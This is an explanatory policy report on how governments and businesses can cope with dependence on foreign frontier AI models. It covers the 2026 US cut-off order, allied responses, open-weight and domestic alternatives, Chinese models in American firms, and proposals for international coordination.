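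Who runs the servers can matter more than where they are. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it in Frankfurt. Having a German company run the servers gives more protection against such demands, but does less to prevent the service from being cut off. The German company still needs new versions and technical support from the American provider, and US export controls may still apply to its copy of the model's weights.

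### What business customers can do

The law firm HSF Kramer recommends that companies check their supply chains for models they cannot do without. A company may depend on Larkspur without knowing it if its accounting software sends requests to Larkspur's API. The firm also warns international companies that their American teams may have access to a tool they are not allowed to share with foreign colleagues.

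A contract can require a provider to tell the customer as soon as a government order arrives, refund prepaid fees and help move data to another supplier, but it can't make the provider defy its own government. Large customers can negotiate such terms, while small firms usually have to accept the provider's standard terms.

A second supplier offers more practical protection if the customer has tested it. Instructions written for one model often work less well on another, so a bank might run the same few hundred tasks on both every month. A second supplier from another country is preferable, because a single government order could cover two suppliers from the same country. If two American models each have a 4% chance of being cut off in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.16%. If the main risk is an order that covers both, the chance is closer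 to 4%.

The customer can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, which no provider can switch off remotely. Dujuan's largest model needs at least 16 H100s, which would cost about $280,000 a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. A company could save most of that by storing the model and renting chips only in an emergency, but the provider's other customers might be looking for chips at the same time.

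## What can other governments do about models they do not control?

A government can keep a foreign model out of its market but cannot force another country to supply one. Most frontier providers are American or Chinese, so Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU depend on decisions by officials in Washington and Beijing. They can reduce this dependence by building their own models, negotiating guaranteed access or adopting open-weight models. They can also try to agree with other governments on who should test and supervise the models they all use.

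### Allied reactions to the June cut-off

The US order against Anthropic came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France. Until then, selected organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, including health care, power and water providers. According to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, several delegations discussed wider access with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The idea was to give access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

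French President Emmanuel Macron called the American measure "strictly nationalist" and looked for a way round it, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026). Canada was more willing to work under American leadership, and supported the US-led coalition to shape international AI rules that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed at a lunch on 17 June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an international forum for testing instead.

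The summit produced no binding commitments. RUSI adds that the leaders did not discuss the order when they met the companies. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but his administration kept the controls for almost two more weeks.

Around the same time, the European Commission announced a "technological sovereignty" package, with a strategy for open-source tools and a proposed law to expand computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Plans like these take months to prepare, so the cut-off probably did not cause them, but Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes it as another boost for Europe's sovereignty agenda.

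In Japan, the developer Sakana AI used the order as a selling point. Graylin and Rosenwasser quote its promise of "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

### Will the United States export weaker models?

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American systems. Japan or Britain, for example, might get a strong model after a short delay, while a less trusted country might get one with fewer abilities and less warning before losing access. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule also sorted countries into groups, but it controlled access to chips and model weights rather than the capability of hosted models.

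A provider could apply stricter filters in some countries with little technical difficulty, much as Anthropic did for the general public with Fable 5.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced technology before. Congress has barred exports of the F-22 fighter since the late 1990s, while allies have bought the F-35. Under export rules in the 1990s, American companies sold web browsers with 40-bit encryption keys abroad and 128-bit keys at home. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations. The weak "export-grade" settings stayed in software long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them, including against Americans.

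The evidence from 2026 supports a more limited prediction, that allies may get access later than American organisations. *Chicago Policy Review* relies mainly on the June order and on OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Both show that the government can delay access or choose who gets it first. Neither involved a weaker version for a particular country, and Fable 5 returned worldwide when the controls ended. The best evidence is Mythos 5, which American organisations got back while foreign partners were still waiting. There appears to be no reported case of a provider weakening a model for one country on American orders.

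A government that suspected this could test for it. Suppose a German agency and an American partner each gave Larkspur's model the same 1,000 tasks, and it solved 55% in Germany and 60% in the United States. Chance alone would produce a gap that large at most about one time in forty.

### Building a model at home

A government would need about 35,000 H100 chips to train a model like Larkspur's dense one in 100 days. Many countries could afford the roughly $170 million for the final training run. Staff, data, failed experiments and chips to serve the public would make the total much higher, and the government would have to pay again for the next model. By comparison, American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review.

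A domestic model would still depend on American chips, which Washington controls. Some countries have leverage of their own. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures the chips. But blocking those supplies would hurt their own exporters, and according to Chicago Policy Review, the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington tries to replace it.

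Many national projects have a more modest aim. RUSI's examples include Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. Models like these can serve local languages well without matching frontier models. Most countries would do better to buy enough computing power to keep hospitals and public offices running on an existing model than to compete with Anthropic.

### Negotiating guaranteed access

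A US ally could accept its dependence on American models and ask for better terms. A framework proposed in Chicago Policy Review would set out how much capability each ally receives, when Washington may restrict it and what protection the ally has against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, check who uses the models and limit their transfer to others.

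Defence trade offers a precedent for such a bargain. Since September 2024 the United States has let many military items go to approved users in Australia and Britain without a licence. Congress made this conditional on both countries having export controls comparable to America's, and the most sensitive technologies remain excluded.

The strength of a guarantee of access depends on who can cancel it. A promise from the Commerce Secretary could be withdrawn in an evening. Only Congress could repeal a guarantee written into statute, though most statutes include an emergency exception for the president. A company's promise is weaker still. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend service there, but it would probably have to obey the order until a judge blocked it. As of early December 2026, no ally appears to have obtained a public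 guarantee of access to American frontier models.

### Adopting open-weight models

No foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a country's own machines. On 13 June, the day after the US order, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call both releases responses to the order, but models take longer than that to train, so at most the order affected their timing and marketing. Singapore's national programme and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think project had already started using Qwen in 2025.

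Chicago Policy Review warns that relying on Chinese AI would create a deeper dependence than relying on American AI. The warning is more convincing for a Chinese cloud service than for a downloaded model, which keeps working whatever Beijing decides. But users still need new versions, and China's draft export rules would require a licence, though an automatic one, for each restricted open-weight release. A downloaded model may also have flaws that its users cannot find.

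### Chinese models inside American companies

Even in the United States, companies that could buy the best American models often choose Chinese ones. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a seven-month investigation of this, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main findings:

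- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them could take six months, but the company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
- Anysphere built its own-brand Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot, which became public only when an outside developer noticed.

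Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so sales figures would not reveal their use of Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model website, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one downloaded model can serve millions of people or none.

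The chairmen compare the trend with the spread of Huawei's and ZTE's telephone network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee argue that models would be harder to trace than equipment because companies adapt and rename them. DoorDash's answers suggest that models would cost less to replace, since it could replace most of its own without touching any hardware. The comparison works best for products like Composer 2, whose customers did not know which model it was built on.

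### Should Washington limit their use?

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, which are not law. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, build an American open-weight alternative, and require an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not imposed a general ban and was relying on narrower measures.

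The case for limits rests on security as well as dependence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widely used Chinese systems can spread vulnerabilities and give Beijing leverage even if nobody there intends it. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A power company has good reason to avoid that risk. But the chairmen acknowledge that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the danger of sending user data to China.

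They also point out that attackers could use these models. An American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and outsiders can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Procurement rules would not prevent such attacks, because criminals can download the model whether or not companies such as Airbnb use it.

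Nearly 200 American start-ups and allied companies, including Y Combinator and Proton, wrote to Trump in July to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models. They said it would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others separately warned that "premature restrictions" on open models in general would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). A licensing system might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

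The start-ups and the chairmen disagree less than it seems, because the start-ups asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, and the chairmen's limits are fairly targeted. Much depends on how far a federal rule would affect products sold outside government. A software company that sold the same product to a bank and a federal agency would have to maintain two versions or drop the Chinese model for both.

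### Four ways to divide the work

Governments that cannot control a model alone could share the job of regulating it.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Who would lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of tests | Common methods and approved laboratories | National testing bodies |
| Lead supervision by the provider's home state | A home regulator with binding powers | Countries where the users are |
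| Shared incident reporting | One definition, one deadline and secure channels | Governments and providers that want to keep incidents secret |
| Joint export rules | A common list of controlled items and destinations | The United States, and allies that want to sell freely |

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts tests done in another. The EU and the United States have done this for some products since 1998. An approved American laboratory can test telecommunications equipment against EU rules, for example. Under a similar agreement for AI models, Larkspur could have its model's hacking abilities tested once, and the EU, South Korea and Brazil would all accept the result.

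The governments would have to agree on seemingly minor details of testing, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so two honest laboratories could report very different results if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. Governments that agreed on a measurement could still disagree about what is acceptable. Brazil, for example, could trust the score and still consider the model too dangerous.

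Home-state supervision already exists in banking, where the authority in a bank's home country oversees the whole group. Inside the EU, the privacy regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases, and a joint board settles disputes between regulators. Under a similar system for AI, the lead regulator for most frontier models would be American or Chinese. For American models, the EU would give up binding powers and rely on a federal review that providers can decline. A home government might also want to keep a dangerous ability secret so that its intelligence services could use it.

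Governments could also share incident reports, which requires less trust. After the Chernobyl disaster, a 1986 convention required states to notify other states of nuclear accidents that could affect them. An AI version would need a common reporting deadline, and even California and New York have different ones. It would also need to protect details of unfixed software flaws, perhaps by requiring a short warning first and the technical report later.

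Joint export rules have a Cold War precedent in CoCom, through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. Each member could veto exceptions. A similar group for AI could promise its members access to each other's models, but the United States would have to give up its freedom to cut off an ally by letter. The rules would not cover Chinese models unless China joined.

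### What governments agreed in late 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is the broadest recent agreement. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed first, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

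The declaration's signatories promise to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information on serious incidents. Developers agree to build ways to shut their models down and to support independent testing "where appropriate". This could lead to mutual recognition and shared reporting, although the governments promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting. The declaration does not commit anyone to keep supplying a model to another country, and continued supply was the allies' main problem in June.

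The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting and that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking means of enforcement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, which would bring the discussion to a group that includes both the United States and China.

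The United States and China have been holding their own talks on AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

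On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot impose one. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

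None of these steps creates a legal duty. The Paris Call is a political declaration, the US–China dialogue has produced no published agreement with binding terms, and the UN framework does not exist yet. A company that breaks a public promise may still face legal action at home under consumer or securities law, but no foreign government could enforce the Paris Call against it.

### Should governments coordinate at all?

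When countries set different rules, governments can learn from each other's mistakes. If South Korea's labels prove useless, Brazil need not copy them. A bad worldwide rule would leave no country with a different rule for comparison. Competition between regulators also protects customers and small companies. If a US-led coalition ran the only approval system, a developer it rejected would have nowhere else to go, and the largest companies would have the most influence over its standards.

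Coordination matters more when one country's mistake harms everyone. Suppose five countries each have an independent 5% chance in a given year of allowing the open release of a model that helps people make biological weapons. The chance that at least one does is about 23%. A joint rule would reduce that risk only if all five followed it, so an agreement without the United States and China would achieve little.

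Smaller countries gain bargaining power by acting together. A provider might leave Brazil to avoid an unwelcome test, but it would be more reluctant to leave Brazil, Britain, Canada and Japan at once. Governments have the most reason to adopt common rules on protecting model weights, reporting serious incidents and measuring dangerous abilities, and much less reason to standardise chatbot notices or complaint procedures.
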